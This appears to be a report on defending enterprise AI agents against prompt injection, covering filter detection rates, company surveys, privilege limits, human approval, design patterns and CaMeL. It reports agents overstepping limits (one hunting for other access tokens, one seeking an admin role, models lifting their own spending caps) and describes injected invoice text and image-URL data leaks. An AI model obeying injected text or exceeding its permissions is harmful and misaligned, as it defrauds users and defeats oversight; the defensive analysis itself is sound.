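Detection rates also change with the test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard's injection filter on a deliberately hard set of prompts, in which the harmless ones contained language that looked like an attack. The filter caught no attacks at the threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Hashmi and colleagues tested five published classifiers on 1,272 injections that NVIDIA had written for agents with tools. None caught any at a threshold set for few false alarms.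 GPT-4.1 mini, acting as a judge, caught 75% with a similarly low false alarm rate.

A supplier's report of no false alarms can be weak evidence if the test was small. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that every larger model it tested correctly passed all 150 harmless queries. With that sample size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, which would mean 240 false alarms a day in the example. The study also found that the default threshold can be a poor choice, as one small model missed 89% of attacks at that setting.

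A filter can also miss attacks by letting through text it failed to classify. One filter in that study treated text as harmless when its own answer was cut off. This tended to happen with hostile text, so the filter's detection rate fell to 55%. A company should ask whether a document goes through when the filter times out or its answer is cut off.

### Detecting a lie

OpenAI criticises "AI firewalling", its term for placing a classifier between an agent and the outside world. It says these classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks, because such attacks resemble the manipulation of people more than a crude command to the model. Recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie or misinformation, and the classifier often lacks the necessary context.

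Suppose the false invoice had no faint passage, only a visible sentence saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving the new account number. A genuine supplier that had changed banks would write the same sentence, so a filter that checks only the text must pass both invoices or block both, however good its model is. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the supplier really has a new account, which a clerk would find out by calling the supplier.

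Many injections are easier to recognise than that. The original faint passage claims to come from the company's own finance department but appears inside a supplier's invoice, which is suspicious whatever it says. OpenAI's argument shows that some attacks would get past any text filter, but filters may still help against the rest. OpenAI doesn't say how often filters miss attacks, and it sells agents that it has trained to resist injections. But its claim is consistent with the adaptive tests, in which Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks did not look harmful, and that a filter that saw them out of context could not have flagged them without producing many more false alarms.

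Giving the filter more context can help. Hashmi and colleagues added checks that compared the user's request with the email the agent had retrieved, such as whether the email asked for an action the user hadn't requested. On one set of attacks, the F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.73. But at the same low-false-alarm setting, the improved system caught only 2% of NVIDIA's injections.

David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. A supplier could show that understanding by publishing results for adaptive attacks, with the number of tries and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

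### The case for keeping a filter

Nasr and colleagues still call filters "useful" because they are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attacks. Proponents of filters add that they make attacks require more effort and produce alerts that can reveal an attacker early.

In tests, some filters stopped most simple attacks, but others stopped few. Chen and colleagues' classifier blocked nearly all the unrevised injections in their test. In Nasr and colleagues' test, PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 30% to zero, while Prompt Guard and Model Armor reduced it by only a few percentage points. Filters also help less when the model already resists most simple attacks. In Chen and colleagues' test, unrevised injections succeeded in 4.0% of tasks without the classifier and 1.4% with it. That reduction could still prevent many incidents at a company that receives thousands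 of such attempts.

Filters force an attacker to make more tries, though not many more. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the average number of tries rose from 10 to 17, counting tasks where the attack never succeeded as 64 tries. In Nasr and colleagues' test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median rose from 13 to between 21 and 46. An automated attacker can easily make a few dozen more tries. Filters protected somewhat better against attacks that had to change something, such as a record or a file, which matter most for a payment agent. The success rate of these attacks after 64 tries fell from 82% to 67%.

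Filtering can also stop the agent from completing legitimate tasks. Chen and colleagues' classifier flagged 7% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 98% to 91%. Sending flagged invoices to a clerk would avoid some of that loss, but the clerk would again spend hours checking invoices.

Alerts may be the most valuable benefit, because users are unlikely to notice an attack themselves. In 182 of the 194 attacks that changed something despite the classifier, the agent also finished the user's task. David C similarly argues that an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, so a company that investigates failed tool calls may catch it early.

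A single alert is weak evidence, since only one in 106 is real in the example, but several alerts from the same sender can be much stronger evidence. An honest supplier who sends 20 documents in a day would set off 0.2 false alarms on average, while an attacker who sends 20 versions of an injection would set off 19 alerts if the filter caught 95% of them. Grouping alerts by sender would make the attacker stand out, unless the attacker used a different address each time or had tested the injections elsewhere first. A supplier whose standard invoice always triggers the filter would also stand out, but a clerk would need to investigate it only once.

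Neither Chen and colleagues nor Nasr and colleagues included a security team that could block a sender after the first few alerts. Their attackers could keep trying until they succeeded or ran out of tries, so the results don't show how much protection a company would gain by acting on its alerts.

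## Why companies treat prompt injection as a filtering problem

Red Hat calls filtering the most common defence against prompt injection but gives no figures. Surveys suggest that only about a third of companies have a filter and that many also lack strict limits on their agents. The idea of filtering influences how people ask about prompt injection more than what companies have installed.

### How many companies have a filter

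In December 2025, VentureBeat reported a survey of 100 technical decision-makers at companies ranging from startups to those with more than 10,000 employees. Of these, 34.7% said their organisation had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". The rest said no or couldn't confirm it.

The 34.7% figure can't come from exactly 100 equally weighted answers, because every share would then be a whole percentage. Perhaps two people skipped the question, since 34 out of 98 is 34.7%, or perhaps VentureBeat weighted the answers. The discrepancy matters little compared with the sampling error, which would be about 9 points in either direction even for a random sample.

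The wording of the question is a bigger problem. VentureBeat presents the 34.7% as the share with "dedicated prompt injection defenses", as if filters were the only kind. Suppose the kitchen-equipment company has no filter but has changed its payment tool to take the account number from the supplier's record. The false invoice could no longer redirect the £4,180, but the company would answer no, and VentureBeat would count it as lacking a dedicated defence. The company would answer yes if it instead had a poor filter and a payment tool that accepted any account number.

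The same article repeats OpenAI's advice to keep an agent logged out of sites when it doesn't need an account there, to check its confirmation requests, and to avoid broad instructions. All three can reduce the harm an attacker does, but the survey question covered none of them.

Other surveys asked about a wider range of controls. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) let respondents choose several controls from a list. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) covers 459 respondents from the second quarter of 2026, and VentureBeat's *Agentic security* covers companies that run agents. The table also includes a result from Check Point's survey, as reported by TechInformed.

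| Survey | Control | Share that have it |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, December 2025 | A purchased product for prompt filtering and abuse detection | 34.7% |
| Darktrace | Prompt filtering or other input and output controls | 34% |
| Darktrace | Identity or role-based controls on access to AI tools | 60% |
| Check Point, in TechInformed | Runtime controls deployed broadly, such as input validation, output filtering and authorisation of tool use | 17% |
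| Kiteworks | "Purpose binding", which restricts an agent to its approved purpose | 26% |
| Kiteworks | A formally deployed kill switch for AI | 30% |
| VentureBeat, *Agentic security* | Scoped permissions enforced while the agent runs | About two-thirds |

Darktrace's 60% figure concerns who may use an AI tool, so it doesn't show that companies limit what their agents can do. A clerk might need permission to use the accounts-payable agent, but the agent could still pay any account. Darktrace also found that 54% had data loss prevention tools, which look for sensitive information leaving the company. These might catch an email containing a supplier's prices, but they wouldn't stop a payment.

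VentureBeat's finding that two-thirds of companies scope their agents' permissions is the best evidence that companies do limit their agents. That is about double the share that EMA found providing least privilege, but a scoped permission can still be too broad. If the accounts-payable agent can pay suppliers but not salaries, its permission is scoped, yet it could still pay an attacker. In the same survey, only about a fifth of companies isolated their highest-risk agents.

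*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes Zeltser and Sounil Yu's survey of more than 300 security professionals. Dedicated security controls were least common for the software connecting a model to its tools, the text passing through an agent, and the credentials the agent uses. A filter would protect the text, and least privilege would restrict the credentials, so many companies appear to have neither. Yet respondents most often named the text and the credentials as their biggest worries, so a lack of awareness can't fully explain the missing controls.

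### The Illumio survey

Illumio sells software that divides a company's network into segments, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. It surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that a person had to approve a year earlier. Of the respondents, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

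Another survey suggests that some companies are becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of organisations with autonomous agents that allow some changes to live systems without human review, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Few companies change policy that quickly, so differences in who answered may explain much of the fall. The two surveys also measure different things, and a company could let AI approve expenses while requiring a person to check its code.

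Three-quarters of Illumio's respondents reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, lists the main types:

- 35% said AI had recommended something that would have weakened security.
- 26% said an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval.
- 24% said AI had accessed data it shouldn't have.
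- 24% said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

These categories don't distinguish prompt injection from ordinary mistakes, and a bad recommendation does no harm if somebody rejects it.

Among respondents, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35% therefore claim visibility without a full audit trail. A company that records only which systems its agent used would miss the changed account number in the accounts-payable example.

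In the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they named their two main controls for AI, explicitly defining the agent's permitted actions came last, at 25%. Guardrails ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight.

At least 44% of respondents must have agreed that limiting access matters more without naming permitted actions as a main control. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because some of these respondents may have chosen outside containment, which also limits what an agent can reach. A company could also have a list of permitted actions but rank it third. The result shows which controls companies consider most important, but not how many have such a list.

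The high ranking of guardrails doesn't show a preference for filters either, because Zorz defines guardrails here as the instructions and constraints built into the AI itself. For the accounts-payable agent, one might be an instruction never to accept new bank details from an invoice. A filter is a separate component, and a company can have either without the other, though both can fail when an attacker finds the right wording.

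Red Hat uses "guardrails" to mean filters. Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice-president of industry strategy, uses the word more broadly, to include what an agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report*, based on an analysis of more than 1,200 organisations, says that over half of those building with AI have agent frameworks with cloud permissions and no guardrails. Counting answers about "guardrails" as answers about filters could therefore make filtering look much more or much less common than it is.

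### A filter is easier to add than a limit

A company can often add a filter without redesigning the agent, and it can use the same filter for several agents. Limiting what an agent can do takes separate work for each one, because an agent that answers customers needs different permissions from one that pays suppliers.

Red Hat describes a design in which an agent without privileges reads outsiders' text and turns it into structured data, and a second agent acts on that data. This design greatly reduces successful attacks in tests, but developers have to build it into each application, and the second agent may perform worse because it receives less context. Other approaches train the model further to treat instructions and data differently, but a company that uses a model through a supplier's service usually can't do this.

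An added component is more attractive to companies that are short of staff and time. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) found that 39% of 183 respondents had trouble finding people with the right skills, and 27% had trouble with integration. Most companies that had adopted generative AI used models hosted by a supplier. In Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 57% said that securing their agents, applications and workflows took a high level of effort.

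Neither survey compared the work of adding a filter with the work of limiting what an agent can do. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security Forecast* comes closest to a direct explanation, arguing that organisations chose controls that were easier to deploy and to explain to auditors. But its example is logging, which doesn't require a new system design, and it offers the explanation as opinion. Filters have a clear technical advantage, but there is little direct evidence that this determines what companies buy.

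Starting with a filter is reasonable when a company needs some protection this week and a redesign would take months. A filter may also be one of the few options for an agent built into purchased software, where the customer can change the settings but not the code.

The difference in effort can be smaller than it looks, though. If the kitchen-equipment company's own developers wrote the payment tool, making it use the account number from the supplier's record might be a minor change. With the filter, staff could spend hours every day checking false alarms, which a buyer who compares only price and installation time will overlook.

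### Limits are hard to define and can stop useful work

Nandakumara told Zorz that companies avoid strict limits on agents because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and because nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. He said they therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

The company could allow the accounts-payable agent to pay only existing suppliers, into the accounts on record, and up to the amount ordered. That would stop the false invoice, but it would also block payments to new suppliers, payments to honest suppliers that have changed banks, and delivery charges missing from the order. Someone in finance would have to handle each exception. Staff would notice every delayed payment but might never learn that the limits had prevented a theft.

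Nandakumara's explanation is an opinion, and his company benefits if customers agree they need stricter limits, but other evidence supports part of it. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 300 chief information security officers (CISOs) and security executives. Fewer than half of the CISOs could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access, or what actions they were authorised to take. A company can't write a sensible list of permissions for an agent it doesn't know about.

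OpenAI also says in its guide that a working credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent could do there. An employee with access to the payment system usually knows which payments need a second opinion, even if nobody has written the rule down. For an agent, someone has to find out what that rule is and build it into software.

Buyers do want limits on agents. In Okta's survey, 80% named excessive access as a concern, and least privilege ranked highest on average among the benefits of a proposed standard for connecting applications. Okta promotes that standard and wrote the list of benefits, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the 80% figure. In three successive VentureBeat surveys, preventing unauthorised actions was the top priority, chosen by 68 to 72% of respondents.

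Some companies may knowingly put convenience first. In Illumio's survey, 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. That can be sensible if the company knows how much harm the agent could do and decides the benefit is worth it, but a company can't make that comparison if it doesn't know what its agents can access.

Loose permissions are a reasonable way to learn what an agent needs during a trial with test payments and invented suppliers. Keeping them once the agent handles real invoices is a mistake, because the company takes on the risk before it has learned how to restrict the agent. By the time it has, employees may have come to depend on actions that the agent shouldn't have been able to take.

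### Security teams buy filters, but other departments design agents

A security team can usually buy a filter from its own budget. To change what an agent is allowed to do, it needs the cooperation of the department that uses the agent, and often the time of developers who report to someone else. RK says security staff often learn of an agent only when it is live. By then, a filter may be the least disruptive thing they can add.

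Companies budget little for securing AI agents. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, a security company. On average, 6% of security budgets went to addressing risks from AI agents, although 97% of respondents expected a serious security or fraud incident involving agents within 12 months. A small budget may lead companies to buy a single product rather than change many agents, but it could also lead them to change permissions, which is free. The survey didn't cover how the money was spent.

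Responsibility is often unclear as well. In Check Point's survey, 44% of respondents said the CISO or security team was primarily accountable for AI security risk, 40% named a committee from several departments, and 36% named IT leadership. These figures add up to 120%, so some respondents must have named more than one "primary" owner.

Zeltser found that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable at fewer than half of organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided. Respondents in that last group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset.

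That comparison involves a small group and covers whether a company has any controls, not which ones it chooses. An organisation that takes security seriously may appoint an owner and buy controls without one causing the other. The claim that divided ownership leads companies to choose filters is therefore an inference from who controls the budget and who controls the design.

A security team can have good reason to choose a filter even when it is a poor choice for the company. The finance department will complain to the team about a limit that delays payments, but if an attacker gets past a filter, the team can at least show that it acted. Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the agent responsible for the outcome, and the CISO responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. In the accounts-payable example, the head of finance would then have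 a reason to help define the limits, because finance would share responsibility for the stolen £4,180.

### What companies learned from web firewalls

Security staff have dealt with hostile text before. A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like known attacks, such as SQL injection. It can protect an old website until developers fix the code, or when nobody can fix it.

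Red Hat compares filters against prompt injection to these firewalls. It considers the firewalls useful for covering holes in applications that a company can't properly secure, but "at best a safety net". The proper fix for SQL injection was the parameterised query.

A team used to this sequence may install a filter as a temporary measure and wait for a similar fix. But Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* points out that prompt injection has no simple patch and requires continuing risk management. If the team never adds limits, the filter becomes its main defence.

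The comparison with SQL injection is also weak because the two attacks look different. An SQL injection has to contain text the database will parse as SQL, so a firewall can look for recognisable patterns. A prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence in any language the model understands.

Many practitioners seem to know this. In Check Point's survey, only 22% rated their current web firewalls and related tools effective against prompt injection, and 71% reported more false alarms. In Illumio's survey, 82% said AI agents need fundamentally different controls from traditional software. If people were choosing filters out of habit, they would presumably have more confidence in the old products.

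Zeltser's survey is some evidence that habit plays a role. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, controls built in-house, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. But existing tools include access management systems as well as firewalls, so reusing them doesn't necessarily lead to filtering.

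The history of SQL injection can also lead people to the opposite conclusion, as when David C uses it to argue for reducing an agent's privileges. None of these surveys covered whether experience with web firewalls had influenced buyers' choices, so this explanation rests on analogy and opinion.

### What checklists ask for and what suppliers sell

Some companies may choose filters to satisfy a checklist. The Cloud Security Alliance says that organisations without a defined strategy for agent security often fall back on existing compliance frameworks. That supports the idea that checklists matter, but doesn't show that they lead companies to choose filters.

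Published guidance covers what agents can do as well as filtering. For companies that deploy agents, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points to isolated environments, least privilege and monitoring. OWASP's list of risks for language models includes both prompt injection and excessive agency, which means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it should.

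Checklists could still favour filters because it is easy to check whether a company has one. An auditor can accept a contract as proof that the company has bought a filter. To find out whether an agent has only the access it needs, the auditor would have to understand its task and examine its permissions. The answer to VentureBeat's December 2025 question is easy to check. A yes is not evidence that an agent is safe, but none of these surveys measures how many companies treat it as if it were.

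Companies that sell filters also have a reason to describe prompt injection as a problem that filters can address. VentureBeat called defence against it "a shipping product category" and named Robust Intelligence, Lakera and Prompt Security. The security company SentinelOne has bought Prompt Security. A large security company that buys a filter supplier can offer the filter to customers who already use its other products.

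Lakera's report shows how a supplier can frame the problem. The company recruited some of its respondents through its professional network and from players of Gandalf, its game about attacking language models. It warns that respondents may be more concerned about security than most. The report recommends runtime protections, including checks on prompts and responses, which Lakera sells. It also recommends other measures, including controls on outgoing data.

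Other suppliers promote limits rather than filters. In their surveys, Illumio, which sells network segmentation, emphasises limits on access, and Okta, which sells identity management, emphasises excessive permissions. If surveys and advertising determined what companies bought, these suppliers would be pushing them towards limits as strongly as Lakera pushes them towards filters.

Specialist suppliers don't seem to have persuaded most buyers. In Check Point's survey, 37% of respondents planned to focus their AI security investment mainly on consolidating around suppliers they already used, while 20% planned to buy mainly the best specialist tools. VentureBeat found in its 2026 survey of 107 companies that OpenAI's guardrails were the most widely used, at 51%, while specialists in agent security "barely register".

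These figures suggest that companies often accept whatever protection comes with the model or platform they have already chosen. This can be a sensible starting point because it saves money and avoids another contract. But a company can also come to rely on a supplier's filter this way without deciding that filtering is the right answer.

Respondents to that survey rated their tools 4.2 out of 5 on average, yet a clear majority planned to change them within a year. The high rating is weak evidence that the tools protect against prompt injection, because a company would be just as satisfied if nobody had attacked its agents or if it hadn't noticed an attack.

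## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

If a hostile invoice gets past the filter and the model follows its instructions, the harm depends on what the agent can do. David C says the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He therefore advises developers to focus more on deterministic safeguards (ordinary software that restricts the system's actions the same way every time) than on keeping hostile text away from the model.

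### The privilege rule

David C recommends giving an agent no more privileges than the author of the text it is reading has. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista.

The kitchen-equipment company's suppliers are allowed to email it, upload contracts and change their own bank details on the website. They aren't allowed to queue payments, open other suppliers' records or send email from the accounts mailbox. Under the rule, the accounts-payable agent loses those three abilities as soon as it opens an invoice. It can still extract the amount and the invoice number, but it can't queue payments or send confirmations, and those tasks are most of its job.

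Applied strictly, the rule removes even more privileges. Anyone can write to the accounts mailbox, so until the company has verified the sender, the sender is a stranger with no right to see the packaging firm's order. If the agent reads two suppliers' invoices in one run, it should keep only the privileges that both suppliers have, so each invoice needs a fresh run with an empty prompt.

The company can restore automated payments by having a conventional program make them instead of the agent. Any supplier is entitled to ask for payment, so the agent may file a payment request with a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount. The program then compares the request with the order and, if they match, pays the account on record. The faint passage could still make the agent file a wrong request, but the attacker could have achieved the same by sending a wrong invoice. Since suppliers can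 change their bank details on the website, someone should phone the supplier on a number already on file before a new account takes effect.

This rule doesn't suit every agent. An office assistant is useful because it can use both a stranger's email and the company's confidential files to answer a question. Under the rule, it would lose access to the files when it opened the email.

### Limits that ordinary software can enforce

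Read-only access is the simplest limit. With it, the agent matches invoices to orders and produces a list, and a clerk makes the payments. An attacker can't move money directly through the agent, but could still get a false account number onto the clerk's list. A read-only agent can also leak data. In EchoLeak, Copilot did so through an image in its answer.

An allow-list permits only listed actions and values. For example, the payment tool might accept only accounts already in the supplier records. Only a quarter of respondents in Illumio's survey said that defining permitted actions was one of their two main controls.

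An allow-list is only as strict as its broadest entry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line program had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. It gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules that allow whole programming languages. The second kind is practically as broad as the first, because a program in such a language can do almost anything. People write broad rules to avoid approval prompts, so a company should decide centrally how broad a rule may be.

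With separate credentials, each agent uses its own account instead of an employee's login and has only the permissions its task requires. The accounts-payable agent could then share contracts but not open the salary folder. The company would be able to see in the logs which agent had acted, and could cut off one agent without locking out an employee.

The agent must also have no access to other credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases in which no attacker was involved. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens. In the other, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control.

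Spending caps limit how much an agent can lose. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it uses software to limit how much any customer can receive. OpenAI recommends building the controls that a human employee would work under in the agent's position.

A spending limit tied to each supplier's orders can expose fraud that a limit per payment would miss. A limit of £5,000 per payment would let the false invoice for £4,180 through. A limit tied to orders would also let it through, but the real invoice would exceed the limit a few days later, and someone in finance would find out about the fraud. The limit has to be in software that the agent can't change, because most of the models in the Cornell Tech and Yale tests lifted their own limits.

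*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that combines several of these limits. The model only proposes an action. The surrounding program checks it against the current permissions, asks a person to confirm it if necessary, and records the decision. The paper offers no measurements and no formal guarantee of safety, so it shows how to arrange such controls but not how well they work.

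### Outgoing traffic, links and sandboxes

A company can configure its network so that the agent's computer connects only to the mail server, the supplier database and the payment system. The agent then can't upload a price list to an unknown website, but it can still send an email reply to an outsider. The restriction also doesn't cover the image in the daily summary, because the clerk's browser loads that image on a different computer.

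OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a list of trusted websites can fail because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link can start on a trusted site and end at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which teach people to click through them.

OpenAI's alternative, Safe Url, checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. A separate program crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to any user's conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load a link or image, Safe Url looks for the address in that record. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's private data, so ChatGPT can load it automatically. If the address isn't in the record, the system prompts the agent to try something else or warns the user that the link may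 contain information from the conversation.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent had this protection and an attacker made it put a supplier's prices into an image's address. That address would never have appeared on the public web, so the image wouldn't load automatically. A supplier's private download link would fail the same check, so a clerk would have to approve it. OpenAI says Safe Url only stops data from leaking quietly through an address. It doesn't make a page's content trustworthy, and it wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong account.

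A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer or network. ChatGPT uses one to run the small applications it creates, and asks for the user's consent if an application tries to communicate unexpectedly. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Sandboxes suit an agent that analyses a spreadsheet better than one that has to reach a mailbox and a payment system.

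### Human approval

A person who reviews an agent's permission requests can notice things that no fixed rule covers, but only by reading them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

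The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so employees protecting their own systems might do better. But the artificial setting doesn't obviously explain why testers who had seen more requests did worse. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the results to explain why it was making an automated approver the default. It reported that this approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

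People seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Many who reject a plan probably just want the work done differently, but they have at least read it.

The kitchen-equipment company could apply this by having a clerk approve the evening bank run once instead of each payment separately, with any new account or unusual amount listed at the top. The approval screen should show the account number from the payment request beside the one on record. The approval shouldn't depend on the agent's explanation, since an attacker who controls the agent can influence that too.

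Anthropic's automated approver, a second model, follows the same principle. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. In an earlier test, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

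Withholding tool results from the approver protects it from injected text, but Anthropic acknowledges that the approver then can't determine where a value came from. For the false invoice, it would see a well-formed payment of £4,180 and an account number, with nothing to show whether the agent had taken that number from the supplier's record or from the PDF.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can do any task unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. They propose narrower agents, designed so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to achieve this, each of which leaves an attacker some influence.

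| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong permitted action, by writing the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
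| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and a further step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, while a second model without tools reads outside text and stores its answers where the first can't see them | Falsify a stored answer |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Falsify the values the program handles |
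| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action that the request first triggered |

One example is an agent that searches a folder for the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. In a simple design, instructions in a hostile file could lead the agent to collect other files and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file included in the email, but could have done the same with an ordinary invoice.

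Plan-then-execute would not protect the accounts-payable agent. Its plan would already include a payment, so the faint passage would only have to change the account number. The pattern works better when the attack requires an action that isn't in the plan, such as sharing another supplier's contract.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply the patterns to an email assistant. They argue that what strangers write should very rarely determine the assistant's actions or their order, so planning in advance would make the assistant only slightly less useful. But if the assistant answers an attacker's email, an injection could still make it search for confidential information and hide it in the reply. The dual-model design doesn't prevent this, because the model that drafts the reply has read the attacker's text. Even a careful user might miss the hidden data when checking the draft.

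### Running an invoice through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-model design with a record of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. It never sees any outside text.
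2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as variables.
3. When the program needs something from an outsider's document, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only the information the program asked for.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value that the program calculates from others inherits their labels.
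5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The labels are called capabilities, the term Hardy used for his solution to the confused deputy problem. They address the same problem by letting software determine on whose authority a value reached a tool.

Suppose the head of finance asks the agent to process today's invoice from the packaging firm. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email and its attachment, uses the quarantined model to extract the invoice number and amount, and looks up the firm's record. If the amount matches an unpaid order, the program pays the amount on the order into the account on record. Otherwise, it sends the invoice to a clerk.

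When the false invoice arrives, the quarantined model reads the faint passage and may be deceived by it, but it can't call the payment tool or rewrite the program. At worst, it returns a wrong number or amount. If it returns the correct amount, the £4,180 goes to the packaging firm a few days early. When the real invoice comes, the order is already paid, so the invoice goes to a clerk.

Suppose the privileged model had produced a carelessly written program that also took the account number from the invoice. The program would try to pay the attacker, but the interpreter would have labelled that number as coming from an email. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a policy that would block the payment because it forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The same policy would block a legitimate payment that took its amount from the invoice, which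 is why the program above uses the amount on the order.

The protection also depends on correct labels. If the company treats everything in its supplier database as trusted, the policy will accept a false account number that someone entered through the website.

The email also influences the program through a condition, because a payment happens only if the invoice matches an order. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which labels track values but not conditions, and a hostile answer reveals private information by determining which branch the program takes. An interpreter can label conditions too, but then every payment in the invoice example would count as influenced by an email, and the company would have to write an exception for payments that match an order.

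### What CaMeL costs

The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. With the two models separated but no policies in force, it completed 67% of the runs with one underlying model and 71% with another. With policies in force, it completed 37.5% with either underlying model. The policies made many tasks impossible, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file.

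Separating the models makes agents complete fewer tasks, even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that a main agent divides among four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it gets an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program.

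CaMeL also uses more computation. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), it used about 28,100 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens per AgentDojo task, compared with 13,500 and 280 for an unprotected agent. Model providers usually charge by the token, so a task would cost between two and a little over five times as much, depending on the relative prices of input and output.

The researchers didn't report running times because they depend too much on network conditions and system setup. The average number of model calls rose from 4.3 to 5.4 per task, which suggests a modest delay, though longer outputs add to it.

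This approach also takes staff time. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it never receives. Each tool needs this only once, but someone also has to write the policies and revise them when the work changes.

### What has improved in 2026

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that completed 65 to 75% of the banking runs with its policies always on, about twice the 37.5% that CaMeL completed with policies. The margins of error are around 20 points because the runs covered only 16 different tasks, but the difference is large.

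Two changes made this possible. Randori first tries out its program in a simulated environment, where it can correct errors without touching real data. The planning model can also mark exceptions, such as allowing a payment to use details from a particular file. It does this before reading any outside text, so an attacker can't use that text to request an exception. Attackers succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs they attacked.

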